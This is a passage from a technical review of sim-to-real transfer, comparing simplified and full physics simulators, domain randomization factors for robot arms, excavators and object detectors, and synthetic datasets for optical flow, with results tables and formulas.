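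The team then searched for the simulator settings whose scores best matched reality. Turning sliding off raised the correlation to 0.844, and adding simulated motion noise brought no further gain. The 0.844 figure is somewhat inflated, since they chose the settings using the same nine policies and the same room. Adding noise may not have helped because the noise model came from other researchers' earlier measurements, which Kadian and colleagues suspect didn't match the conditions in their laboratory.

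Sliding harmed the simulator's usefulness as a test more than it harmed the policies trained with it. Among the policies using only a colour camera, the one trained with sliding but no noise had a path efficiency of 0.61 on the robot, compared with 0.33 and 0.44 for the two trained with noise but no sliding. The best policy overall, at 0.74, used a depth camera and was trained without sliding.

In the simple-motion simulators that Truong's team built later, a robot that would have hit something stayed where it was. The simulators therefore simplified motion but not collisions, which matter a great deal to a navigation policy.

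Habitat's default setting, which lets robots slide along walls, can still produce misleading results. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) studies robots that must find the place shown in a photograph. A small network trained only by trial and error had seemed to rival a much larger one that had first learned to compare images. With sliding on, the small network succeeded in 83.6 per cent of episodes and the larger one in 90.5 per cent. With sliding off in both training and testing, the small network succeeded in only 31.7 per cent and the larger one in 81.7 per cent. Some of the loss comes from the task becoming harder, because a robot that doesn't slide can get stuck against a wall.

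Designers can also keep a policy away from the parts of a simulator that they don't trust. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained a soft robotic fish with a fluid model that has no wake and no memory of earlier motion. In this model,

thrust ∝ (A × 2πf)²,

where A is the size of the tail stroke and f its frequency. Halving the stroke and doubling the frequency gives exactly the same thrust, so the simulator can't tell a slow sweep from a fast flutter. A policy that controlled the motor directly settled on the flutter, mostly outside the 1 to 4 Hz range in which the team had fitted the model to the real fish. They therefore made the policy choose among rhythmic strokes with a limit on frequency. In simulation, this kept 97 per cent of the tail's motion (measured by velocity power) below 4 Hz, compared with 44 per cent for direct control.

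In an outdoor pool, the fish came within 20 cm of its target in 13 of 22 undisturbed runs, even though the simulated motor barely resembled the real one. Maloney and colleagues never ran the unrestricted policy on the fish, so they don't know whether the flutter would have failed.

### Tasks that need accurate physics

Spot could use a policy trained without simulated legs because Boston Dynamics had already built a controller that walks well. The company doesn't publish that controller, so nobody outside could have simulated it. The full-physics policies were trained to steer a different controller, so the experiment compares simple motion with detailed physics of the wrong system. It doesn't show how simple motion would compare with an accurate simulation of Spot, or how it would work on a robot that follows commands badly. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a less reliable controller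 may need a better noise model.

A walking policy has no such controller beneath it. It sets the joint targets itself, so errors in the simulated motors affect it directly, as they did on ANYmal. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, propose using a simple simulator for only the first part of training. They argue that when a humanoid is scaled up by a factor c in every dimension, the motor gain it needs to hold itself up grows roughly as c⁴, but the available torque grows only as c³. In a robot twice as large, the same random change in a joint target therefore uses twice the share of the available torque. Reinforcement learning explores by making such changes, so a large robot in an accurate simulator spends much of its early training at its torque limits.

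*Too Much of a Good Thing*, a position paper against excessive realism in simulation, describes training two policies for the humanoid Apollo. The first learned on a simplified robot with soft motors and no joint friction, latency or torque limits. The second learned to reproduce the resulting movements in a simulator that engineers had checked against the real machine, and only this second policy ran on the robot. The paper therefore still relies on an accurate simulator for the final stage. It presents only one case study and no measured comparison with ordinary training.

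Contact also limits how crude a simulator can be. Truong and colleagues say that tasks such as handling objects with fingers can't be learned from simple motion and need accurate simulators. Gao and colleagues go further and argue that real data are hard to replace where contact, deformation or motor behaviour decides the outcome. For robot arms, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that more realistic physics helped somewhat, but less than more realistic images did. *Isaac Lab* (2025), NVIDIA's account of its robot simulator, cites assembly policies trained with detailed contact simulation that succeeded 83 to 99 per cent of the time on real robots without further training. A simulator that only moved a peg to its next position would leave out the jamming and sliding that make assembly difficult.

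### Faster physics since 2022

The argument from experience depends on full physics being slow, and graphics processors have since made it much faster. *Isaac Lab* reports that eight graphics processors ran more than 900,000 frames per second for a task in which a robot hand lifts an object, and more than 1.6 million for an arm opening a drawer. Both figures include the time spent on learning. Truong's team got about 83 full-physics steps per second from eight older processors. Each of those steps covers a second of the robot's time and a frame usually covers far less, but even if a navigation step needed 60 frames, 900,000 frames per second would amount to 15,000 steps per second.

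Those two tasks use no cameras, but a navigation policy needs visual input. Let p be the computing time spent on physics for each decision, and r the time spent on everything else, including rendering images. Removing the physics speeds up training by a factor of (p + r)/r. The factor of 23 in the 2022 experiment implies that p was about 22 times r. In Isaac Lab's tasks with cameras or similar sensors, rendering typically takes more computing than physics, so p is smaller than r and switching to simple motion would less than double the training speed.

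The saving could be larger for a policy that decides only once a second. It needs one image for every 240 physics steps, so physics could still take up most of the computing time. Policies that control joints usually need a new observation after only a few steps.

Researchers now train navigation policies under full physics and run them on real robots, and *Isaac Lab* lists several. These successes show that detailed physics doesn't prevent transfer, but they don't show whether simple motion would have worked as well with less computing. Truong and colleagues had already argued that faster simulators wouldn't settle the matter, because harder tasks will exhaust any computing budget. Speed also doesn't correct a simulator's errors, and if the A1's widening gap between simulators did reflect overfitting, more training steps would give a policy more opportunity to learn those errors.

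## Robot arms: changing the geometry of a scene against changing its look

Varying the height of a simulated table by up to 3 cm during training improved a real robot arm's performance more than varying the background with a library of 11,000 textures. Jin, Zhu and colleagues report this in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, which also found realistic images more useful to robot arms than realistic physics. They conclude that varying a scene's geometry matters more than varying its look. Their run counts also fit a narrower explanation, that the real table or camera wasn't in quite the same position as in the simulation.

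### Five factors, added one at a time

Jin and colleagues tested a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually build such a network from a pretrained model of images and text, and this one was built around a 7-billion-parameter language model. The team generated 100 simulated demonstrations for each task and training condition, then trained the network by imitation to reproduce the recorded joint movements.

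The robot had two arms and one forward-facing colour camera. Its five tasks were to press a bell, put a cup on a coaster, hit a block with a hammer, stack two bowls, and pick up two bottles, one with each arm.

The team started with a clean simulator and randomized one factor at a time, drawing a new value for each demonstration. They ran the policies on the real robot without training them on real data, making 1,560 attempts per condition and well over 10,000 in all. The table averages the success rates over the five tasks. The altered simulations had textures, distractors, lighting, camera positions and table heights that were absent from the training data.

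| Factor randomized in training | Range | Altered simulations (%) | Real robot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | – | 19.4 | 7.2 |
| Distractors | drawn from 731 objects | 21.8 | 8.4 |
| Lighting | colour, type, intensity, position | 26.0 | 12.9 |
| Background | 11,000 textures | 27.4 | 15.4 |
| Camera position | up to 1 cm | 32.6 | 20.8 |
| Table height | ±3 cm | 38.6 | 26.6 |
| All five | as above | 52.8 | 37.8 |

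Table height came first in four of the five tasks. With the bottles, camera position did marginally better, by 42 successes to 40 in 260 attempts. The lower rankings varied more between tasks. Background beat lighting for the cup, bowls and bottles, while lighting was slightly ahead for the bell and the hammer. The paper doesn't mention retraining any policy with a different random seed, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance differences in training.

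The gains also overlap. The five separate gains add up to 48 points, but randomizing everything at once gained only 31. Randomizing some of the factors may correct the same problem, most likely table height and camera position.

Varying appearance still helped once the geometry varied. Varying table height alone gave an average of 24.1 per cent, while varying table height, camera and background together gave 30.8. These averages leave out the bell, because the paper's summary and detailed counts disagree on it. The team didn't test table height and camera without a third factor, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from the background.

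### Failures in an ordinary scene

In the real-world tests, the team began with a base scene that had a white background, fixed lighting, the same objects as in training and no clutter. They then changed the table's texture, the lighting, the objects or the number of distractors, one at a time. In every condition they also moved the objects around a three-by-three grid. They never deliberately changed the table's height or the camera's position.

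The success rates below are percentages of all their runs across the five tasks. The cup task counts double because it had twice as many runs.

| Randomized in training | Base scene | New backgrounds | New lighting | Distractors | Changed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| Distractors | 13.3 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| Lighting | 21.7 | 10.6 | 17.2 | 6.4 | 11.1 |
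| Background | 23.3 | 16.9 | 16.7 | 7.8 | 13.9 |
| Camera position | 34.2 | 16.7 | 25.8 | 12.8 | 21.9 |
| Table height | 41.7 | 24.2 | 31.9 | 15.3 | 28.9 |

Varying the table height helped most in the base scene, where it beat clean training by 30 points. It should have made little difference there if it worked by preparing policies for the changes in the tests. Something other than those changes was making the clean policies fail, even with familiar objects on a plain background.

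A small error in the simulated position of the table or camera could make the gripper miss. Suppose the camera looks at an object along a line 45 degrees below the horizontal, and the real table is 3 cm lower than the simulated one. The object is then 3 cm further away horizontally than it would be at the simulated height. A policy that relies on the simulated height would stop the gripper 3 cm short and 3 cm too high, which is enough to miss a bell. In general, a height error h seen along a line at angle a below the horizontal produces a horizontal error of h / tan(a). Demonstrations at many heights push the network to use other cues, such as an object's apparent size.

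Jin and colleagues don't report how closely the real camera and table matched the simulated ones, so this is a guess. A shortcut learned in training could have a similar effect. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (2025) points out that a policy can infer the camera's position from the table and floor if the robot always stands in the same place relative to them. That estimate may be wrong in a room that looks different.

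The appearance factors had some of the effect designers expect. Policies trained with distractors kept about two-thirds of their base success rate when the real table was cluttered, while the other policies in the table kept about a third. But the distractor-trained policies completed the task so rarely overall that the table-height policies still had a higher success rate in clutter, 15.3 per cent against 8.9. The two-thirds figure is rough because it is based on 16 successes in the base scene and 32 in clutter.

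### Creating the mismatch on purpose

Saxena, Bronars and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Learning from Large-Scale Datasets for Robot Manipulation*, avoided this uncertainty by working in simulation, where they could decide exactly what differed. They note that people who collect robot data often rely on intuition. They trained a policy on a few demonstrations of the target task plus a larger set in which one factor didn't match the target. They then widened the variation of one factor at a time in the larger set. The table shows success on the target task, in per cent.

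| Factor that doesn't match | Target data only | Larger set added | Camera varied | Object texture varied | Table texture varied | Object position varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 17 | 43 | 90 | 43 | 43 | 30 |
| Object texture | 30 | 93 | 97 | 90 | 90 | 93 |
| Table texture | 43 | 67 | 80 | 63 | 83 | 70 |
| Object position | 10 | 27 | 47 | 33 | 27 | 57 |

Varying the mismatched factor usually helped most. Object texture was the exception, because the policy already succeeded 93 per cent of the time despite the mismatch. The unrounded scores are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests 30 runs each, so the gap between 80 and 83 per cent would be a single run.

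These results support both readings of the Jin study. Varying the camera helped most when the camera was wrong, as expected under the narrower explanation. But it also raised success by 13 points when only the table texture was wrong, and by 20 when only the object positions were, which supports Jin and colleagues' broader claim about geometry.

Saxena and colleagues found that matching the data to the target can work as well as varying it. They took DROID, a large collection of real robot demonstrations, and selected those that resembled the target task in respects such as camera position. Training on this selection beat training on the whole collection by up to 70 per cent on some real tasks. A team that builds its own simulator could do the equivalent by measuring the real camera's position and copying it, much as engineers fitted ANYmal's simulated motors to the real ones.

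### How wide to vary, and how often

Jin and colleagues varied geometry narrowly and appearance very widely, so their ranking can't be explained by too little variation in textures. The narrow geometric ranges may still have affected the result. Moving the camera by 1 cm barely changes the task, while moving it around the table changes the task completely. *MOVE* (2025) reports that success fell steeply as its developers randomized the object's position, then the target's, then the camera's angle over half a circle. *CLASS* (2025) cites earlier findings that even minor differences in camera position between demonstrations can substantially degrade a policy trained by imitation. If Jin and colleagues had moved the camera much more with the same 100 demonstrations, they might have found that camera variation hurt performance.

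How often the simulator draws new values also affects the ranking. With one draw per demonstration, 100 demonstrations contain at most 100 different backgrounds. Drawing at every step raises that to about 8,500 for the bell task, which takes 85 steps on average. When Jin and colleagues switched to drawing at every step for three factors, average real-world success across the tasks rose from 15.4 to 21.0 per cent for background and from 20.8 to 26.7 for camera position, but only from 12.9 to 13.7 for lighting. They kept table height and distractors fixed within each demonstration, because changing them partway through could make the task impossible.

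Randomizing the background every frame thus worked as well as randomizing the camera position once per demonstration, and randomizing the camera position every frame worked as well as randomizing the table height. Jin and colleagues think that constant change stops the policy from overfitting to a static scene and makes it focus on the objects that matter. The improvement may also have come simply because the network was trained on more backgrounds and camera positions. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that holds the number of different backgrounds constant and varies only how often they change.

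### Better pictures and more practice

Realistic rendering mattered a great deal, separately from how much the look of a scene varied. Jin and colleagues trained policies with all five factors randomized at three levels of rendering quality. Real-world success averaged 15.2 per cent with the simplest renderer, which doesn't trace rays of light, 30.2 with basic ray tracing, and 37.8 with the best renderer. Randomizing all five factors with the simplest renderer did worse than varying table height alone with the best one.

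They call the improvement beyond the middle setting marginal, which is fair for the bell (46 to 50 per cent) but not for the cup (23 to 41 per cent).

Unrealistic physics did less damage. The team cut gravity from 9.81 to 0.05 m/s² and friction from 0.5 to 0.001, and made the objects bouncier. Training with these settings lowered the average real-world success rate from 37.8 to 30.1 per cent. One likely reason is that the policy copies demonstrated movements, whereas a walking policy has to discover its own by trial and error in the simulator. The effect varied widely between tasks. Success hardly fell for stacking bowls, but it halved with the bottles and dropped from 11.5 to 2.7 per cent with the hammer.

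The team then added reinforcement learning. They first changed the model to choose from a fixed set of movement codes and retrained it on clean demonstrations, which gave 5.6 per cent success on the real robot. The policy then practised by making several attempts at each simulated task, and training favoured the attempts that did better than their group's average. Success on the real robot rose to 33.4 per cent after practice in a clean simulator, with none of the five factors varied, and to 42.8 per cent after practice with randomization.

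So practice alone helped more than any single factor had in the first experiment. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning generalizes better than imitation. But the imitation policy started out weak, and practice gave it far more experience than the 100 demonstrations had, including experience of its own mistakes. They didn't compare the practiced policy with one trained on more demonstrations. Some of the apparent sim-to-real gap in the clean policies may just be poor learning of the task.

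### An excavator for which soil mattered most

*Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (Kadokawa, Alcantara Tacora and colleagues, 2026) found that varying camera properties during training helped less than varying soil or obstacle properties. The policy digs objects out of the ground with a 12-ton excavator. Before each scoop, it receives a map of ground heights and a map marking the obstacle, and chooses where to dig, how deep, and how far to drag the bucket. The team first randomized all three groups of properties during training, then retrained with each group left out in turn. On seven obstacle shapes in simulation, average success was 91.2 per cent with everything randomized, 76.5 per cent without camera variation, 69.2 per cent without obstacle variation and 61.4 per cent without soil variation.

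The camera's position varied by 10 cm along each axis and its angle by 10 degrees, which isn't a small range. But the excavator policy never receives a colour image. A separate detector, trained on real photographs, finds the obstacle, and software converts the camera's depth readings into a map in the machine's own coordinates. The detector and software therefore do much of the work of relating the picture to positions on the ground. A policy like Jin and colleagues' has to learn that relation itself, so errors in camera position probably hurt it more.

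The soil group also includes some geometry, namely the height of the ground, which varied by half a metre either way, and the heaps of soil covering the obstacle. The policy trained without soil variation had no heaps in its training, and the one trained without obstacle variation had only a single box before being tested on shapes such as a bar 1.5 metres long. The test simulator varied all of these, so the ablation measures how much each omission hurts a policy's performance in that simulator.

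On the real excavator, Kadokawa and colleagues' fully randomized policy succeeded in over 90 per cent of attempts, while a policy trained with almost no randomization and a simple fixed rule each succeeded in under 20 per cent. Randomization as a whole clearly helped on the real machine, but the ranking of the three groups of randomizations comes only from simulation.

Factors can also rank differently when each is removed from a full set than when each is added to a clean one. The overlapping gains in the Jin study suggest that table height and camera variation may correct the same fault. If they do, either looks valuable when added alone, but removing just one from the full set may make it look almost useless because the other still corrects the fault.

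### Can irrelevant variation do harm?

Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, warn that a policy can do worse in the real world if designers vary irrelevant factors, or vary relevant ones too much or too little. They make this claim in their introduction, but none of their experiments isolates it. The Laikago's slower trot after randomization is evidence that varying relevant factors can do harm. The arm experiments offer little evidence that varying irrelevant ones does. Even with distractors, the least useful factor in the Jin study, average success was slightly higher than with clean training. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) comes closer to the warning, arguing that variety in environments and objects is crucial but that some other kinds of variety may confuse training.

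Mozifian and colleagues' theory is more favorable to randomization than their warning. They treat randomization as a series of interventions, or deliberate changes to chosen variables. Two situations are equivalent if every action brings the same reward in both and leads to equivalent situations with the same probabilities. According to their theorem, any intervention that preserves this equivalence, such as repainting the table, improves generalization, even if the result looks unrealistic. However, the proof doesn't cover limited training data, and a network with 100 demonstrations may learn the task less well because it also has to learn to ignore the paint.

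The theorem applies differently to the two geometric factors in the Jin study. Moving the camera changes only the picture, and the same arm movement still works. Raising the table requires a different movement, so the theorem gives no assurance about table height, the factor that helped most.

In simulation, Mozifian and colleagues found that policies trained on varied colours still failed with new colours unless an additional training objective pushed the network to represent equivalent situations similarly. On a real arm that had to touch a target, two policies trained with such an objective succeeded in 8 and 7 of 10 attempts, and one trained without it succeeded in 5. Ten attempts per policy are too few to tell whether the policies differ in reliability.

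### Using a ranking on another task

None of these rankings is fully reliable for another task. In the Jin study, only the top of the ranking was fairly steady across the five tasks, even though they all shared a robot, a camera and a room. Saxena and colleagues found that the best factor depended on what they had mismatched, and the excavator ranking depends on a policy that receives maps instead of pictures.

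When an arm acts directly on images from a fixed camera, varying the camera's position helped more than varying textures in both the Jin and Saxena experiments, except where the mismatch was in the table texture itself. Geometry is therefore a reasonable first thing to vary for a similar arm, provided the rendering is already good.

Before generating more data, a team can test the guess by running the clean policy on the real robot with the table raised and lowered by a centimetre or two. If the success rate rises sharply at one of those heights, the simulated scene is probably misaligned, and correcting it may achieve much of what randomization would. If the success rate doesn't change, the team could add small batches of data for each factor and see which ones help. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) develops this approach by fitting a separate curve to each factor.

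## Object recognition from rendered pictures: how much realism matters

People who render pictures to train object detectors, networks that draw a labelled box around each object they find, have held two opposed beliefs. One is that the pictures should look real, because a network works best on images that resemble its training data. The other, which comes from domain randomization, is that colours and surfaces should change at random from picture to picture, so that only the object's shape stays the same and the network has to learn it. Researchers who train networks to estimate motion have had the same dispute. For detectors, the most recent experiments suggest that placing objects realistically in the scene is worth the effort, that random surfaces work better than realistic ones, and that a realistic background makes almost no difference.

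### A copied street against random cars

*Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues, 2018) compared realistic and random pictures of cars as training data. The realistic pictures were the 2,500 images of Virtual KITTI, whose makers used a game engine to recreate KITTI, a collection of real street photographs, as closely as they could. For the random pictures, the team took 36 downloaded car models and covered each car with one of 8,000 unrelated photographs. They placed up to 14 cars at random positions and angles among distractors such as cones, spheres and trees, lit the scene with 1 to 12 lights, and pasted the result over another random photograph.

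They trained three detectors on each set and tested them on 500 KITTI photographs. The score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the cars and raises fewer false alarms.

| Detector | Random pictures | Virtual KITTI | Advantage of random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 46.3 | 36.1 | +10.2 |
| R-FCN | 71.5 | 64.6 | +6.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 78.1 | 79.7 | −1.6 |

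The random pictures gave better results than the realistic ones with two of the three detectors, though not with the best one. But there were 100,000 random pictures, 40 times as many as in Virtual KITTI. When the team trained Faster R-CNN on only 2,500 of them, it scored 74.2, which is 5.5 points below its score with the realistic set of the same size. With 10,000 or more, the score varied between 77.2 and 80.2 without a clear trend. This three-point variation makes the 1.6-point gap in the table too small to mean much. Overall, each realistic picture helped more than a random one, but random pictures were so easy to make that using more of them made up most of the difference.

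The detectors date from 2015 and 2016, so the scores themselves are now of historical interest. The scores are also slightly too high for both sets, because the team stopped training when the score on the test photographs levelled off and reported the best result.

In *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Alghonaim and Johns (2020) also found that a small number of high-quality renderings worked better than a large number of poor ones for estimating the pose of a real object. They found it important to randomize distractors and textures as well, so good rendering didn't remove the need for variation. Better rendering also helped in later robot-arm experiments by Jin and colleagues.

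### Lighting

Tremblay and colleagues then removed one component at a time from the random pictures. They used 50,000 images and a version of Faster R-CNN that scored 73.7 with all components included.

| Change to the random pictures | Effect on average precision |
|---|---|
| No random brightness or contrast added after rendering | −0.1 |
| No distractors | −1.1 |
| No alterations at all after rendering (crops, flips, noise and so on) | −1.7 |
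| 4,000 textures instead of 8,000 | −2.2 |
| No random textures on the cars | −4.7 |
| Fixed lights | −6.1 |

Only the last two effects are clearly larger than random variation. Distractors, which the team had presented as a new component, made little difference here, unlike on Tobin and colleagues' cluttered table. This may be because the background photograph in every car picture already supplied plenty of irrelevant detail.

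In *A New Benchmark*, Tang and Jia (2023) found that varying the lighting in training pictures hardly mattered. They used the rendering program Blender to make 120,000 pictures of objects from ten classes, then trained a network to name the object in each. They repeated this several times, each time holding one factor fixed, and tested every network on new pictures in which all the factors were randomized.

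| Factor held fixed | Fixed at | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.6 |
| Light | one of two positions, or a narrow range of distance or height | 86.5 to 87.1 |
| Distance to the camera | one of three distances | 68.8 to 80.8 |
| Surface | metal | 79.6 |
| Surface | moss | 68.6 |
| Surface | fingerprints or plastic | 50.3 to 50.4 |
| Camera position | one of four positions | 24.6 to 33.8 |
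| Background | none | 17.7 |

Values within a single factor also differed in their effect. Making every object metal lowered performance by 8 points, while making every object plastic lowered it by 37. Tang and Jia conclude that designers should look into sampling some values more often than others.

Their result for light conflicts with the car experiment less than it seems to. Their generator moved a single lamp around but never changed its colour or type, so fixing the lamp in place removed little variation. The test pictures had the same limited lighting, whereas KITTI's photographs have real sun and shadow. As with the excavator, the ranking comes only from synthetic tests. On real photographs, the fully randomized network was right only 23.4 per cent of the time.

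Altering pictures after rendering improved accuracy on real photographs more than rendering extra pictures did. When Tang and Jia gave the network a continuous supply of new pictures, strong data augmentation (random crops and colour changes) raised its accuracy on real photographs from 25.0 to 42.8 per cent. Accuracy on synthetic pictures again moved in the opposite direction, falling from 98.2 to 96.3 per cent. The benefit also depended on the type of network. Strong augmentation changed a vision transformer's accuracy on real photographs by less than one percentage point.

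The best recent evidence on lighting comes from factories. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026) trained current detectors only on pictures from their renderer, usually 4,000 of them, and tested the detectors on real photographs from three datasets. They repeated each training run six times. Their own dataset, I-AsSET, has 508 photographs of 32 small parts such as washers, screws and steel balls. The other two are a robotics set with ten kinds of object and an automotive set with three.

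Randomly coloured lamps improved detection on all three datasets. The team also changed how the renderer chose brightness. It set the brightness of picture number f out of N to

E = E_max × u^γ, with u = f/(N − 1).

If γ = 2, half the pictures get less than a quarter of the maximum brightness. The team reasoned that people adjust industrial cameras to avoid overexposure, while drawing brightness evenly produces too many washed-out pictures. Favoring darker pictures helped on the automotive set and marginally on I-AsSET, but didn't help on the robotics set.

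### Placement and viewpoint

On I-AsSET, dropping the parts onto a surface under simulated gravity helped more than both lighting changes combined. Without gravity, the renderer left parts wherever it had randomly placed them. When ingredients were removed one at a time from the full recipe, removing gravity also hurt performance the most. The robot-arm and excavator experiments each used only one of these two kinds of ablation, so this ranking has better support than theirs. The physics here only determines where objects come to rest, and is much simpler than the detailed physics that navigation policies could do without.

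The likely reason is that several of the parts differ only in size. An object's size in a picture is proportional to its true size divided by its distance from the camera, so a washer floating at four-fifths of the table's distance looks the same as a washer 25 per cent larger lying on the table. Size in the image is therefore much more useful for identifying a part when the parts in the training pictures all rest on a surface at a realistic distance than when they float. The fully trained detector named the right part in 41 of 51 photographs that showed a single part from these look-alike families, where guessing would get about half.

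Next, the team gave the simulated camera the real camera's lens characteristics, which improved the score again without adding any variation.

Varying the viewpoint can even hurt performance. Dehban, Borrego and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Domain Randomization on Object Detection*, rendered 30,000 pictures of boxes, cylinders and spheres with a fixed camera and 30,000 with a moving one. They trained SSD, one of the detectors from the car experiment, on each set and then on 175 real photographs. The detector trained on the fixed-camera pictures did slightly better on 49 test photographs, although nobody had aligned the simulated camera with the real one. The test set was small, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of viewpoint because the light moved along with the camera in the second set.

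Dehban and colleagues think the moving-camera version would have performed best if the real camera had moved. Tang and Jia's results fit this explanation. They tested on pictures showing objects from every side, and networks trained on a single viewpoint failed on most of the test pictures. Varying the viewpoint in training therefore helps mainly when it will also vary in use.

### Surfaces and backgrounds

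Dehban and colleagues also compared four kinds of artificial surface: flat colours, colour gradients, chessboards and Perlin noise, a cloudy random pattern. They left out one kind at a time from sets of 6,000 pictures. Before the detector was trained on real photographs, leaving out Perlin noise hurt its performance most and leaving out flat colours hurt it least. After that training, the detector did better without flat colours. Yet when Ani, Basevi and Leonardis (2020) reviewed the textures used in earlier projects, in *Quantifying the Use of Domain Randomization*, they found that most had relied on flat colours.

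The factory experiments compared random surface materials with ones the team picked by hand to match each part. The detector scored 95.1 on I-AsSET with random materials and 92.5 with matched ones. The improvement was largest for shiny parts such as steel balls. The team thinks that with matched materials, the detector had learned the simulated reflections, which differ from real ones. Random materials also caused some new errors, such as confusing rubber rings with washers of the same outline, because the detector could no longer use material to tell them apart.

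Surfaces scanned from the real parts did worse still. Three-dimensional scans used for both shape and surface scored 86.6, while the same scanned shapes with random materials scored 92.8. A scan also records the light and shadows on the part at the time, and the renderer then adds its own. Replacing random backgrounds with a scan of the real surroundings changed the score only from 92.5 to 92.1.

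The random materials, however, were physically based, unlike the crude colours of 2017. They reflected light plausibly, and the renderer traced that light realistically. But the team did not match each part to its true material.

### Ranking textures without training a detector

Ani and colleagues looked for a way to choose textures without training a network on each. They rendered a cereal box with ten kinds of random texture and measured how far each set of pictures was from a "real" set. They tried two measures. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance by which the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares means m and covariances C,

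FID = |m_a − m_r|² + Tr(C_a + C_r − 2(C_a C_r)^½),

where a stands for the artificial set, r for the real one, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. They then trained networks to locate the box and checked whether a smaller distance went with a smaller error.

Distances between raw pixels predicted the networks' errors poorly. Against a black background, the distances separated the textures into clear groups, but the errors varied too much to tell those groups apart. With photographs as backgrounds, the distances no longer gave a clear ranking. Ani and colleagues got better results by comparing the pictures' features inside a network trained on ImageNet. Zigzag textures then ranked best on both distance and error, and patterned textures generally did better than plain ones. The distance and error rankings still differed for some textures with added Perlin noise, the pattern Dehban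 and colleagues had found most useful.

The "real" pictures were also rendered, using the box's scanned label, so the method has not faced a real camera in this experiment. FID has a further weakness for domain randomization, because it penalizes variety. With a single feature, it reduces to

(m_a − m_r)² + (s_a − s_r)²,

where s is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in real pictures. A broad synthetic set with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 covers all of reality and has a distance of 4. A narrow set with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 has a distance of only 1.25, although about half of the real values lie outside the range from 0 to 2 that contains nearly all its examples. A designer who picked the smaller distance would pick the set with the worse coverage.

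Neither distance accounts for the task. Factory pictures rendered with scanned surfaces would presumably be closer to the photographs than those rendered with random materials, but the detector trained on them was worse.

### Starting weights, baselines and real photographs

These studies disagree partly because their networks started from different weights. In the car experiment, Faster R-CNN started from weights trained on ImageNet. When Tremblay and colleagues used weights trained on COCO, a collection of photographs that includes cars, the random pictures scored 83.7 and Virtual KITTI stayed at 79.7, which reversed the ranking. Starting from random weights lowered the score by about 12 points with 100,000 pictures, a much larger drop than Tobin and colleagues saw on their simpler task. Tang and Jia's comparison of factors used random starting weights throughout.

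The result of an ablation also depends on what stays in the pictures. The factory team's baseline already had random backgrounds, many distractors and camera distances chosen to suit the real set-up, so their experiment can't show how much those helped. The result depends on the objects too. Gravity is valuable when two washers differ only in size, but it would probably help less with Tang and Jia's classes, which differ in shape.

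Adding real photographs to the training data shrinks most of these differences. With 100 added, Virtual KITTI scored 84.5 and the random cars 84.2, while the same 100 photographs alone gave 59.3. Adding the random pictures to all 6,000 real photographs still raised the score from 96.5 to 98.5. On I-AsSET, adding five real photographs reduced the gap between random and hand-picked materials from 2.6 points to 0.2. Without real photographs, the designers could not have seen this gap, because both versions scored 99.3 on held-out synthetic pictures.

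## Optical flow: hand-designed scenes against scenes found by search

A network trained to estimate motion from flat pictures of chairs sliding over photographs did better than one trained on moving 3D scenes. Mayer, Ilg and colleagues (2018), who designed both datasets, report this result in *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Learning Disparity and Optical Flow* and call it surprising. Three years later, another team used a search program to choose the scene settings instead of setting them by hand.

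Optical flow is the apparent motion of every pixel between two frames of a video. For each pixel, a network outputs two numbers, u and v, which give the distance the pixel moved across and down. Researchers score the result by its average endpoint error, the distance in pixels between where each pixel really went and where the network put it:

EPE = (1/N) Σ √((u − u′)² + (v − v′)²),

where N is the number of pixels, u and v are the true motion and u′ and v′ the prediction. If a pixel moves 3 across and 4 down and the network predicts no motion, its error is 5.

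The training data has to be synthetic because people can't label motion precisely enough. A person can draw a box around a car in seconds, but can't enter the movement of several hundred thousand pixels. Reijalt, Gielisse and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models* that following even tens of points through a few seconds of video takes hours. KITTI, the collection of street photographs, has only about 400 pairs of frames with known motion, which its makers worked out from laser scans and 3D models of cars. The other standard test, Sintel, has 1,041 training pairs. It is also synthetic, but artists made its scenes for an open-source animated film.

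### Chairs against 3D scenes

To make a pair of frames for FlyingChairs, a program pastes cut-out pictures of chairs onto a photograph of a city or landscape. It then slightly shifts, turns and resizes each chair and the background to make the second frame. Because the program sets every movement, it can compute where each pixel went. The designers picked chairs because they have thin parts and complicated outlines, and because a picture of flying chairs has almost nothing in common with a real scene. If a network trained on it worked elsewhere, it must have learned to match points rather than recognise familiar scenes.

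FlyingThings3D was the more sophisticated successor. Its objects are realistically lit 3D models that travel in straight lines while the camera also moves. Mayer and colleagues also made two datasets by hand, Monkaa from another animated film and Driving from simple street scenes that imitate KITTI. They trained a FlowNet on each dataset. The table gives the endpoint errors, so lower is better.

| Training data | Sintel | KITTI |
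|---|---|---|
| Sintel (908 pairs) | 6.42 | 18.13 |
| FlyingChairs | 5.73 | 16.23 |
| FlyingThings3D | 6.64 | 18.31 |
| Monkaa | 8.47 | 16.17 |
| Driving | 10.95 | 11.09 |

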